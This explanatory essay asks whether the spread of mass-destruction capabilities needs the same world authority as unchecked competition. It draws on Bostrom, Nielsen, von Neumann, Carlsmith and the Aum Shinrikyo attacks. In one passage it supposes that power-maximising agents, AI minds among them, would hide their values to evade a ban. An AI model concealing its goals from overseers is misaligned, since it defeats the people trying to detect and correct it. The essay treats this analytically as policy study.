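# Does the spread of mass-destruction technology call for the same central control as competition does?

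## The question and how the cases are compared

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or individuals. People mostly use the word for nuclear weapons, but it also applies to methods of making pathogens or breaking into computer networks. Governments and companies already restrict many such capabilities, through measures ranging from sellers turning away suspicious customers to treaties that provide for inspections. Some writers on the long-term future doubt that these measures would be enough if the power to kill very large numbers of people became cheap and common. They ask whether the world would then need a central authority able to stop anyone, anywhere, from using that power.

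A related, older question is whether competition calls for central control. According to one argument, unchecked competition would eventually leave power with whoever cares only about power, and only a single controlling authority could prevent that. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this problem in a public talk in July 2025. He thought the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, but he also found the control this would take frightening. In passing, he mentioned "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy everything if many people had access to them, and raised the question of whether they would create a need for similar control, without pursuing it.

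If proliferation calls for the same authority as competition does, someone unpersuaded by the argument from competition has a separate reason to want that authority. If lighter controls would be enough for proliferation, the case for a world authority depends on competition alone.

### What a recipe for ruin would be

The phrase "recipe for ruin" comes from the scientist Michael Nielsen, whose *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) used it for simple, easily executed and immensely destructive methods that are close to ungovernable. His *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) gave a stricter test, under which an individual or small group with typical education and resources must be able to follow the recipe, and the result must be catastrophic damage to humanity. Nuclear weapons fail that test by a wide margin, since the Manhattan Project cost more than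 $20 billion in today's money. Nielsen writes that nobody knows of a recipe for ruin at present. He expects somebody to find one eventually if science continues under its existing institutions, though he admits that this is an intuition and that whether people share it seems to depend on their training.

Forecasts of related dangers do little to settle the question. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, drew on a tournament in which 170 people debated long-run risks and then gave probabilities. Half were generalists with a good record on short-term forecasts and half were subject experts. The median generalist gave a 4% chance that, by 2100, a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, and the median expert gave 10.25%. The groups disagreed much more about extinction, and Clancy calculates that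 the experts' answers imply an annual risk 140 times the risk implied by the generalists' answers. These figures are only loosely related to recipes for ruin, because they also cover pathogens from well-funded state laboratories.

### How this differs from competition

Competition here means rivalry in which winning brings more power, so whatever wins power spreads, whether or not it is good. The harm comes from many actors who follow ordinary incentives, or from a few who outgrow the rest. In an arms race, for example, two states both end up with larger arsenals than either wanted. They could in principle prevent this by agreement, since both would gain. Agreement could not stop a rival that wants growth for its own sake, and some writers conclude that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, could do so.

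The danger from proliferation is that one actor among a great many could do irreparable harm once, even if everyone else behaves well. That actor need not gain anything, and an attacker who releases a pathogen may die of it. An authority therefore has to act before a recipe for ruin is first used, whereas with competition it can let a rival grow for years, as long as it acts before the rival is too strong to stop.

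Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), drew a similar line between technologies that change what people can do and those that change what they have reason to do. His example of the first is home biology kits that would let anyone with basic training kill millions, and his example of the second is a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first. The hypothesis of the title is that continued technological development will make devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. The two worries overlap in practice, because competing states develop weapons that other people may later copy, and a state that fears its rivals has a motive to cheat on any ban.

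### Why a ban on the harmful part is difficult

John von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) gave an early and still influential account of why the obvious remedy, keeping the useful techniques and forbidding the harmful ones, might not work. Von Neumann, a mathematician, was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He wrote the essay for a *Fortune* series on what America would be like in 1980. According to The Free Press, most of the other contributors were cheerful.

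Von Neumann started from the size of the earth. Technology kept enlarging the area that any one operation affected, and by the 1950s there was no more room to absorb the effects. He had in mind nuclear weapons and deliberate climate control, where measures in the Arctic might alter the weather in temperate countries. The knowledge needed for benign climate control would also serve for climatic warfare. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together everywhere, he wrote, "that it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". As evidence, he cited attempts to keep military science secret, which in his experience succeeded for perhaps five years at a time.

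He then asked what a ban would take. A ban on a dangerous technology has to last, unlike a military secret, which is useful even if it is kept for only a few years. Whoever breaks the ban gains an advantage over those who comply, so enforcement has to be worldwide. He thought the only authority capable of that would be "of such scope and perfection as to signal the resolution of international problems", so a world able to build it would already have solved the problem it was meant to solve. His main objection was that prohibiting invention goes against the whole spirit of industrial civilisation. That left a long series of small, sensible decisions, with no guarantee that they would succeed.

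There are at least two replies to this. First, Clancy points out that a delay of several years, which von Neumann thought feasible, could be very valuable now if protective technologies are on their way. Second, von Neumann's argument is mainly about knowledge and technique, but many dangerous capabilities also require a particular physical item. A government can control that item without having to separate beneficial science from harmful science.

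### Chokepoints, and the balance of attack and defence

A chokepoint is a scarce material, machine or service that every route to a dangerous capability requires. For nuclear weapons, the chokepoint is material such as plutonium, which nobody knows an easy way to make and whose distribution is controlled by treaty. The price of energy is not a barrier. Nielsen calculates that a kilotonne of explosive yield contains a little over 4 trillion joules, which would cost around $50,000 as wholesale electricity.

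Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that the main obstacle to biological weapons had been the difficulty of the laboratory work, whereas for nuclear terrorism it had been access to materials. Skill is harder to control than materials because nobody can lock it in a vault or count it at a border, and better tools or teaching can reduce how much of it a person needs. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen argues that the basic danger of superhuman AI is that it would confer raw power and lower the barriers to dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI itself escapes control.

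The other basic term is the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with how hard it is to prevent or absorb the attack. Fire, for example, threatens a city much less once there are fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building rules, even though matches are as cheap as ever. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune. The order of inventions matters too. Nielsen's example is an effective missile shield, which would have a different effect if it arrived before many states had long-range missiles than if it arrived after. He also allows for "dominant" recipes for ruin, against which no defence works well whatever the circumstances. If one exists, he thinks the only protection may be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it.

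So the need for control depends partly on facts about physics and biology that nobody chose, and partly on what people build first.

### A scale of central control

Central control is the power of one authority, or of a few acting together, to stop others from doing something. It comes in degrees, from a licensing requirement to a world government, and people misunderstand each other when they argue about it with different degrees in mind.

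| Degree of control | How it works | An everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary supplier rules | Sellers decide whom to refuse, and no law compels them | A supermarket chain that chooses not to sell energy drinks to children |
| National licensing | A state forbids the activity without a permit and punishes offenders | A driving licence |
| International inspection | States keep their own facilities but let outsiders check them | Drug testers who call unannounced on athletes from every country |
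| International ownership | A joint body owns and runs the dangerous facilities, and no state may have its own | A block of flats with one shared boiler, where no resident may install another |
| World authority with permanent enforcement | One body can detect and stop the activity everywhere, by force if necessary, and nobody can leave or abolish it | A national police force, in a country with no border and no elections |

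Real arrangements combine these. For instance, a treaty with inspectors usually relies on each member state to license its own companies. The scale ranks arrangements by who holds the power and how far it reaches, not by how closely they watch people. A single state that reads all its citizens' messages intrudes far more on their lives than an international inspector who counts fuel rods.

### Five questions to ask of each case

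Seven cases offer evidence on how much control the spread of dangerous technology requires: the proposal for a single authority to curb competition, the attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, Bostrom's plan for surveillance and global governance, the control of nuclear weapons, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the safeguards on AI models with dangerous hacking skills, and a proposed treaty on AI computing power. They differ so much that comparing them requires a fixed set of questions.

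Control may have to cover a few dozen governments, the firms that sell some specialised product, or every adult alive. A scheme that works on a small number of large organisations may have no equivalent for individuals, because there are too many of them to negotiate with and no threat will deter some of them.

Control could require watching a material, a machine, an order form, a line of research or a person's conduct at home. Societies have so far mostly watched products. Nielsen observes that they ban leaded petrol and asbestos but leave alone the basic chemistry from which both came. He supported that approach for most of his life but now doubts it can last forever, because with a recipe for ruin, the knowledge itself might be nearly all an attacker needs.

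The cases differ in how many failures a control scheme can tolerate. A few illegal cans of leaded petrol do little damage, so a regulator only needs to catch most offenders, whereas even one failure to stop a weapon that could end civilisation is too many. Most real dangers lie somewhere in between, and for these we also have to consider what is lost by preventing them. Clancy estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. In his model, faster science remains worthwhile as long as the new dangers it brings kill less than about an additional 0.15% of people each year, or some 12 million in a world of eight billion. This high tolerance holds only if no possible failure would end civilisation. Once Clancy allows for that possibility, the result depends on whose forecasts one believes and how much one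 values the distant future.

Von Neumann assumed that control would have to be permanent, but it might be needed only until a vaccine, a software repair or some other defence is ready. In that case, even an imperfect scheme that delays the danger by five years could be a success. Against a dominant recipe, no defence would arrive to end the need for control. Permanent control would be hard to sustain, because the institution's later leaders and the states that pay for it would have to keep wanting the same thing.

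A central controller needs checks of its own, because any body strong enough to stop a hidden attack can probably be turned against its critics too. Nielsen notes that most existing surveillance systems grew up with little outside oversight and seldom divide the work among bodies with different motives. He finds this hopeful because many obvious improvements remain untried, though it is unclear whether they would survive an emergency. The controller also needs checks against mistakes. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. One government had full control of the weapon, but its experts had got the physics wrong.

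## The single authority proposed against competition

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), well before his paper on vulnerable worlds, Bostrom argued for a single authority as a safeguard against competition. He thought evolution could lead to a future full of complex, intelligent and productive systems in which almost nothing that people care about survives. He concluded that under some conditions only a single authority, which he called a singleton, could prevent this.

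### How competition could remove what people value

Many things people value, such as music, games, humour and idle conversation, take time or resources. Some of them probably spread because they once helped people reproduce, for instance by showing a possible partner that one had wit or energy to spare. In a different economy, they might no longer bring enough advantage to make up for the time and resources they take.

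Bostrom imagined an economy of software minds that can copy themselves. A mind that does nothing but work earns more than one that takes evenings off, so it can pay for more copies. A mind might also replace parts of itself with ready-made modules that do the same job more cheaply. If it replaces enough of them, it may no longer experience anything, yet it would still outcompete minds that refused. This requires minds to differ in how much they spend on leisure or on keeping their original parts, copies to inherit the difference, and resources to be scarce. Given enough time, most minds would be of whichever kind copies itself fastest, although nobody chose that outcome.

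Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is farming, which is a partial precedent. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced.

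Many uncompetitive practices persist today, which seems to contradict this. For example, Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make those countries less competitive. He gives two reasons why such practices might not last. Incomes are now far above subsistence, but they can't grow forever on fixed resources, and population growth could eventually bring them back down. Technology also changes too quickly now for any set of practices to win before conditions change. If it ever stopped changing, selection would have time to eliminate the less competitive practices.

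### Why local control would not be enough

A government could try to resist this inside its own borders. It could forbid the creation of minds that care only about competing, or change the rewards, say by taxing such minds and subsidising others. Either policy would make its territory grow more slowly than one without it. Bostrom therefore thought local control could only be temporary, since the places that opted out would end up with most of the resources. Lasting control would require an authority with no rivals outside its reach.

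A singleton, as Bostrom (2005) describes it in *What is a Singleton?*, can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

The definition is otherwise very broad. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that unobtrusively enforced a few background rules. Bostrom even counts a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another, provided that enough people follow it, they can detect violations, and it coordinates behaviour worldwide. But if every arrangement that reliably solves global coordination problems counts as a singleton, the claim that only a singleton could solve them is close to true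 by definition. It leaves open whether the world would need anything like a police force that nobody can leave or abolish.

Assadi is more useful on this point because he separates the possibilities. He thinks any one of three conditions could in principle stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many independent actors, or a strong advantage for defenders, which would let a community ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without all three, its probability is at least

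P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Someone who gives each of these a 50% probability has to accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future. To get that lower bound under 1%, they would need to put each at about 20%, which takes a lot of confidence about politics and technology in the distant future. Even a low bound wouldn't mean the danger is small, because a world government could exist and still fail to restrain competition.

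Coordination without a ruler sometimes works. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the fishing area into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot per day, so everybody got a turn at the good ones, and the fishers policed the system themselves. Assadi also cites the international campaign against CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In both cases, though, the participants wanted the shared resource to last, and it is much less clear what coordination can do about somebody who doesn't.

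### Rivalry that agreement can end

Bostrom listed arms races, a wasteful race to settle space, and undesirable evolution as problems that a singleton would solve. Carlsmith thinks writers too often treat these problems as one. An arms race is negative-sum, meaning it leaves every participant worse off than an available alternative would, so they all have a reason to agree to stop.

Lasting agreements between rivals can still be hard to reach in practice. Assadi gives the example of two countries that both believe the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of the disputed resources, but those resources would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from making new demands. One proposed remedy is for countries to hand over large deposits that they would lose if they broke the agreement. Another is for rivals to jointly build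 machines that enforce it.

The software in joint inspection machines can be rigged. In 2015, a programming competition asked entrants to write innocent-looking software for inspecting nuclear warheads that would secretly help one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead, which would let a country get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. So agreement may need inspectors and better technology, but it doesn't obviously need a supreme authority.

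The race to settle space is a less clear case. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled settlers who spread by launching craft called "seeds". Each seed starts a colony at a new star and later launches seeds of its own. He assumed that the first to arrive keeps the star, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights against craft moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

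If settlers at the front could keep up with the wave of colonisation and still increase in number, some of them could pull ahead by launching slightly earlier or flying slightly farther, though they would have fewer descendants. The front becomes stable only when settlers who keep up can no longer increase in number. On average, just one of the seeds launched from each star then survives to settle another, and an enormous amount of growth goes into launches that nearly all fail.

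Carlsmith treats this as a standard case of negative-sum rivalry, in which all the racers would rather go slower. That is right if they all want the stars for some further purpose. But Hanson also assumed that the settlers' values are diverse or changeable, and that colonies are independent enough to act on them. The front would then gradually fill with settlers who care about being there and would not want to slow down. An agreement that would fix the race at the start could therefore fail to fix it later. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, adds that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, which suggests that an agreement's timing matters as well as its terms.

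### When good values are themselves a handicap

The harder problem arises when competition favours some values over others even though nobody is wasting anything by their own standards. Whether this problem exists depends on an idea that the AI researcher Paul Christiano set out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The idea is roughly that an agent with good values can copy any strategy that helps an agent with bad values gain influence, and use the influence it gains for something better. The name comes from game theory, where the first player in certain games can use any winning strategy that the second player might have.

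For example, a utilitarian and a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would both gather, defend and invest resources in much the same way. They would differ only at the end, in whether they used those resources to create happiness or paperclips. If the assumption holds, people with good values who control 99% of the world's resources today can expect to control about 99% later.

Carlsmith suspects that the assumption is false in important ways. His main counterexample is an agent that wants growth for its own sake, which he called "locust-like" in the talk before regretting the word and suggesting "power maximiser". If burning up a galaxy would let them reach the next one 1% faster, the utilitarian and the paperclip machine would hesitate because they have plans for the galaxy. The power maximiser has no other use for it, so it would go ahead. The others can't offer it a slower race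 that leaves more for everybody, because it doesn't value what is left.

Such an agent should still accept a settlement if a war would reduce its growth more. But it won't accept for long a settlement under which it stops growing, so a deal could divide up territory for a while but couldn't end the competition.

Carlsmith gives several other ways the assumption could fail. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal. The most competitive strategy may involve suffering or tyranny that they object to in itself. They may have fragile human beings to protect. They may spend resources on ensuring that their successors share their values, while a rival doesn't care. Or they may lose because they stop to think and a rival doesn't. He admits that this is partly cheating, because he can pick whichever rival the good values do worst against. The handicap matters only if competition actually produces that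 rival.

The usual answer is to stop such agents from arising or from growing strong enough to matter. Carlsmith considers these constraints:

- a ban on creating agents with locust-like values
- limits on settling space
- limits on reproduction and other growth
- limits on technological progress
- limits on building up military power.

The ban on power maximisers is the narrowest of the five constraints, because it would leave everyone with other values alone. But enforcing it requires finding out what an agent values, and a power maximiser that knew about the ban would have a strong reason to hide its values. Launches, populations and weapons are easier to count. An authority that couldn't determine agents' values would have to rely on the other four constraints, which restrict everybody.

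### Whether AI makes control necessary sooner

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a related argument about the nearer future. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. If AI replaces that work, the dependence weakens, and people could gradually lose influence even if no AI system seizes power. The paper discusses remedies such as taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight. Governments could adopt these without a singleton, but a government that adopted them alone might fall behind its rivals, which is the problem Bostrom identifies with local control.

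Carlsmith agrees that human labour will not stay competitive in the long run, but replies that labour is separate from the values that direct it. Just as parents can hire a guard for their children without being good at guarding, people could own highly competitive AI systems that work on their behalf. That would solve the labour problem if the systems served their owners and the owners kept ownership of them. It would not help if some owners, or some systems, wanted growth for its own sake. So the loss of human jobs doesn't by itself show that the world needs a supreme authority, and the case for one still depends on competition between values.

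### How much time an authority would have

A simple calculation gives a sense of how demanding the control would be. Suppose a group's resources grow faster than everyone else's by a rate *s* per year. After *t* years, the ratio of its resources to theirs is multiplied by e^(*st*), since growth that both sides share cancels out. The strategy-stealing assumption is, in effect, that *s* is zero.

A group that starts with one part in a million must increase its odds a millionfold to reach parity. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so this takes 13.8/*s* years.

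| Growth advantage *s* per year | From one in a million to 1% of all resources | From 1% to half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 920 years | 460 years | 1,380 years |
| 0.05 | 184 years | 92 years | 276 years |
| 1 | 9 years | 5 years | 14 years |

If the group's advantage is 1%, an authority that failed to notice it until it held a hundredth of the world's resources would still have more than four centuries to respond. The authority could also recover from mistakes. Ignoring the group for a decade raises its odds by about 10%, while a single intervention that cuts them to a tenth delays parity by 230 years. If a hundred groups slipped through at the start instead of one, parity would come 460 years sooner but would still be more than 900 years away.

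The response might not have to be violent either. A levy that slowed the group's growth by one percentage point would cancel its advantage, and a slightly larger one would make the group shrink relative to the rest. Bostrom has something like this in mind when he writes that a singleton could deliberately reshape which traits succeed. Such control could be mild and tolerate many failures, but it would have to be worldwide and more or less permanent, because the levy must reach every place the group might move to and stay in force for as long as such groups can arise.

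Several assumptions behind these numbers could be too optimistic. The most obvious is the size of *s*, since software that copies itself could have an advantage of 100% a year or far more, which would leave little time to build institutions (see the bottom row of the table). The advantage might also increase as the group grows. Assadi discusses the possibility that full automation would let growth feed on itself until it hit physical limits, in which case whoever automated first could pull away from everyone else.

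The group might not start small. Carlsmith points out that people and organisations can come to value money or power for its own sake after pursuing it for other reasons. If this happened in many places at once, there would be no single tiny group to watch. If these people and organisations already held 1% of the world's resources, the first two-thirds of the timetable would be skipped.

Parity may also be the wrong threshold. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but Assadi notes that it has far more than a twentieth of South Korea's political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul. An authority would have to act before a group became too dangerous to confront, which could be long before the group reached parity.

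The industrial revolution offers a rough historical check. According to Assadi, it raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and he suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. Britain's rise multiplied its odds (its share divided by the rest of the world's) by about 17. The same increase would take a country from 15% to about 76%, so reaching 95% would require a considerably larger jump. Still, 76% might well be enough for conquest, and Britain's rise shows that a single burst of growth can achieve what would take several centuries with a small, steady advantage.

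But *s* might not stay positive. Carlsmith doubts that competitiveness is a single scale, since A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. In his example of a shark against a gorilla, the winner depends on whether they meet in water or on land. A group that does well in one environment might stall in the next.

### A competitive world might keep much of what matters

One objection to the argument is that the outcome would not be so bad. Power maximisers that spread across galaxies would have to build spacecraft, solve new problems and keep learning. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether every mind that can model itself and the world is conscious. If every such mind is, a hypercompetitive future would contain a great deal of consciousness. Such a future could also be varied, more like an ecosystem than a universe of identical machines. Assadi adds that today's world is largely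 the result of evolutionary processes and contains many good things.

Neither of them finds this very reassuring, because goodness and competitive success are different properties, and optimising hard for one may break a loose connection with the other. Equals benefit from cooperating, for example, but that gives nobody a reason to be kind to the weak. Carlsmith concludes that unrestrained competition might turn out all right, but that the chance of something terrible is too high to simply let it happen. He is judging under deep uncertainty, and somebody who thinks consciousness and pleasure are hard to separate from intelligence could reasonably accept more competition than he would.

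### Defenders might have the advantage

If territory is easy to defend, good values don't need to win everywhere. The Andaman islanders kept their way of life for thousands of years because farming societies lacked the ships to reach them, and distance could likewise protect settlers in space. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other altogether. Assadi notes that communities whose values put them at a disadvantage could compete hard until they were safe and only then turn to what they care about.

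Waiting until the end of a journey to build something worthwhile could slow a spacecraft very little, because carrying the instructions adds hardly any weight. If the instructions slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. There might also be too few generations for selection to have much effect. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's settlers go through many generations because they make short hops, whereas settlement by long-range flights takes only a few.

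All this depends on facts about space warfare that nobody knows, and on people being willing to put off what they want for a very long time. One reader who replied to Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence is dominant in space at perhaps 80%, and so expected unrestrained power maximisers to destroy about a fifth of the future's value. The same reader raised an exception closer to a recipe for ruin. Physics may allow vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread and destroy everything it reached. If an agent with modest resources could set it off, holding territory would not protect anyone, and somebody would have to police everywhere.

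### Control might be impossible, or worse than the competition

There has never been a world state. Assadi points out that even one that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a small fraction of the time that the Earth remains habitable, and competition would resume when it broke up. Carlsmith adds that selection happens at many levels at once, among firms, ideas and factions as well as whole societies, so an authority might suppress it at one level and miss it at another. Selection might even happen within the authority, where ambitious officials tend to rise. A civilisation restrained by its authority could also lose to aliens that hadn't been restrained, although Carlsmith guesses there are none within reach.

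Technology could make lasting control more feasible. AI systems don't have to age or die, error-correcting codes can preserve their goals, and an operator could in principle reset a system that had drifted. Bostrom thinks that better surveillance and even mind control could make a singleton permanently stable, and that one will more likely than not form eventually. But these techniques would preserve a bad regime just as well as a good one.

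Bostrom takes seriously the danger of a bad singleton, a single authority over the whole world. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system, others overtake it, its people may emigrate, and foreign inventions and examples eventually reach those who stay. Another state may also intervene. None of this would help under such an authority, because nothing would be outside it. Carlsmith worries about incompetence and stasis as much as cruelty. He compares those in control to the guilds and monopolies that kept newcomers out, and to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

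Bostrom answers that a good singleton could keep many different societies within it and let them try different things. But the singleton's leaders would decide how much difference to allow, and they would have the most to fear from an experiment that worked better than their own rule. Trying to create a singleton could also be dangerous, particularly if one country sought to impose it on others strong enough to fight back.

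How much of this risk is worth taking depends heavily on *s*. With an advantage of 1% a year, delaying the decision for a century multiplies a power maximiser's odds by about 2.7, which makes little difference if it holds only a millionth of the world's resources. People could use the time to find out whether defence is easy in space, whether such agents arise at all, and whether anyone has designed an authority that its subjects could correct. With an advantage of 100% a year, the same delay would decide the competition in the power maximiser's favour.

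## Aum Shinrikyo and the arithmetic of rare attackers

An authority has centuries to respond to a group whose only advantage is growing 1% a year faster than everyone else, but the police had only about five years to respond to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect. After doing badly in an election in 1990, the sect turned to hastening the end of the world, and in March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Its biological weapons programme, the largest known outside any government, apparently harmed nobody.

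Much of what outsiders know about the sect's weapons comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the project for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His team interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the sect, some of whom were on death row.

### The sect and its aims

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara ran in Tokyo. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, puts its membership in Japan at about 4,000 in 1989 and 10,000 in 1995. It had another 30,000 followers in Russia and elsewhere, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo: Once and Future Threat?* (1999) reports that one leader estimated the sect's net worth in March 1995 at about $1.5 billion. That may be too high, but the sect clearly had plenty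 of money from donations, courses, restaurants, a computer business and extortion. Bleek says it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.

Aum became violent gradually. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. In 1989 members killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave. Later that year they killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier and made it harder for anyone involved to leave. About a dozen leaders carried out the attacks themselves. Ordinary members staffed the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what the facilities were for.

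Over the same years, Asahara's prophecies changed from an apocalypse that his followers could avert, to one that only they would survive, and finally to one that they should bring about. Bleek links the last change to the 1990 election, in which the sect spent millions and won hardly any votes.

The individual attacks also had narrower purposes. The sect released sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994 because three judges who lived there were about to rule on a land dispute that the sect's lawyers expected it to lose. Olson thinks the Tokyo attack was meant to kill as many police officers as possible before a planned raid, but other accounts describe it as a diversion.

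It is unclear whether Aum belonged to what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the few actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Its members were willing to kill many strangers, but they expected to survive and might have hesitated to use a weapon that would spare nobody.

### Casualties, and why there were not more

The Matsumoto attack killed 8 people and injured 140, according to *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, which took the injury figure from trial records. For Tokyo, the agency gives 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, having counted as injured everyone who received a victim's benefit. A fourteenth victim died in 2020. In 1999, Olson counted just under 3,800 injured, nearly 1,000 of whom needed hospital treatment, so the total depends a good deal on what counts as an injury.

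The biological programme had no known victims at all. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a paper about a different sect, notes that Aum failed in ten separate attempts to use biological agents in a city. Several of the reasons had to do with people and organisation:

- The head of the programme had trained in a neighbouring branch of biology and had little practical feel for the work he was doing.
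- The leaders kept the work among themselves for secrecy, which shut out people with the right skills. They also avoided ordinary scientific suppliers, for fear that the police would trace an order.
- The sect recruited educated people, but most were young and inexperienced. In 1994 it tried to hire Russian chemical weapons engineers and failed.
- Leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, as Danzig's team found, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).
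- Shortly before the sarin attack in Tokyo, a member with a part in another biological attack on the subway decided not to load the agent.

Bleek considers the failure overdetermined, meaning that if the sect had solved any one of its problems, the others would still have stopped it.

Aum did better with chemistry than with biology. Danzig's team thought this was partly because biological work requires more tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily write down, whereas a trained chemist can get further by working from documents. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites scholars who disagree. The sociologist Harry Collins has argued that even using a bread machine takes tacit knowledge. If he is right, Aum's uneven results may be due more to whom it happened to recruit than to any lasting difference between the two sciences.

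The sect's persistence is less reassuring. Asahara concluded from the biological failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Yet the sect returned to biology several times, and it went on killing with sarin after accidents in its own plant. Danzig's team warns, in the summary that Wittes (2011) reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, that such a group's failures may be a sign of success to come if it keeps trying. Aum had the will to kill on a large scale but lacked skill and a sensible organisation, both of which another group might have.

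### Why the police were late

The police had many chances to investigate the sect more closely. In 1990 they arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase, without knowing that the sect was building chemical weapons facilities on the land. The sect's leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming, dismantled their facilities, and did not seriously resume work on biological weapons until 1992. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the sect's buildings. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

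The most detailed account of the final year is a 2025 book by Kakimi Takashi, then the most senior official overseeing the investigation. The Nippon.com review *“Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?”* summarizes it. After the Matsumoto attack, the local police focused on an innocent resident. By August 1994 the authorities knew that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin, and that one of the casualties was a judge in a case against the sect. On 16 November the national forensic laboratory confirmed sarin residue in soil from near an Aum facility.

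The raid came on 22 March 1995, two days after the subway attack and more than four months after the laboratory result. Officials feared for their officers' lives and needed protective clothing from the Defence Agency. They also wanted to send experienced Tokyo investigators, but the Tokyo force had no jurisdiction because the sect had committed no known crime there. It gained jurisdiction in February 1995, when members abducted a Tokyo man, who died. Six Tokyo police officers were Aum followers, and one may have warned the sect about the raid.

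Japanese law also had a gap. Wittes quotes the columnist David Ignatius, who wrote that the police couldn't prosecute anyone for making poison gas because no law specifically banned it. Japan has since outlawed making or possessing sarin and created specialist police units.

A national police force with power to act across the country, a law against making nerve agents and a prompt laboratory test would probably have been enough to stop the sect, without a world authority or even a new kind of surveillance. Danzig's team describes the pursuit as "remarkably lax", but thinks that even occasional police action badly disrupted the programmes. The team also warns against hindsight, since anyone judging the sect's abilities at the time would have had incomplete information.

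This applies to other attackers only to the extent that they resemble Aum, which had thousands of members, about two dozen properties in Japan and a history of murder. One person with instructions for causing mass destruction might leave almost no trail, and Bostrom proposes far more extensive surveillance with that kind of attacker in mind.

### How many people would do it

Nobody knows how many people would use such a weapon if they had one, and the number matters a great deal. The philosopher Émile Torres found examples of "omnicidal" actors, people who would kill everyone if they could, among apocalyptic believers, radical environmentalists and school shooters. These examples show that the wish exists, but not how common it is or how many of those people would act on it.

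Attack records suggest that attempts are rare. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02% of terrorist attacks on record. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* lists only one successful attack with a highly dangerous pathogen over that period, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Investigators concluded that the sender was a US biological weapons researcher who had stolen a sample from his own laboratory. He already had the skill and access that Aum failed to acquire.

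Expert opinion has not been a reliable substitute for data. After Aum, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). No terrorist attack with such a weapon killed as many people as they feared in that time.

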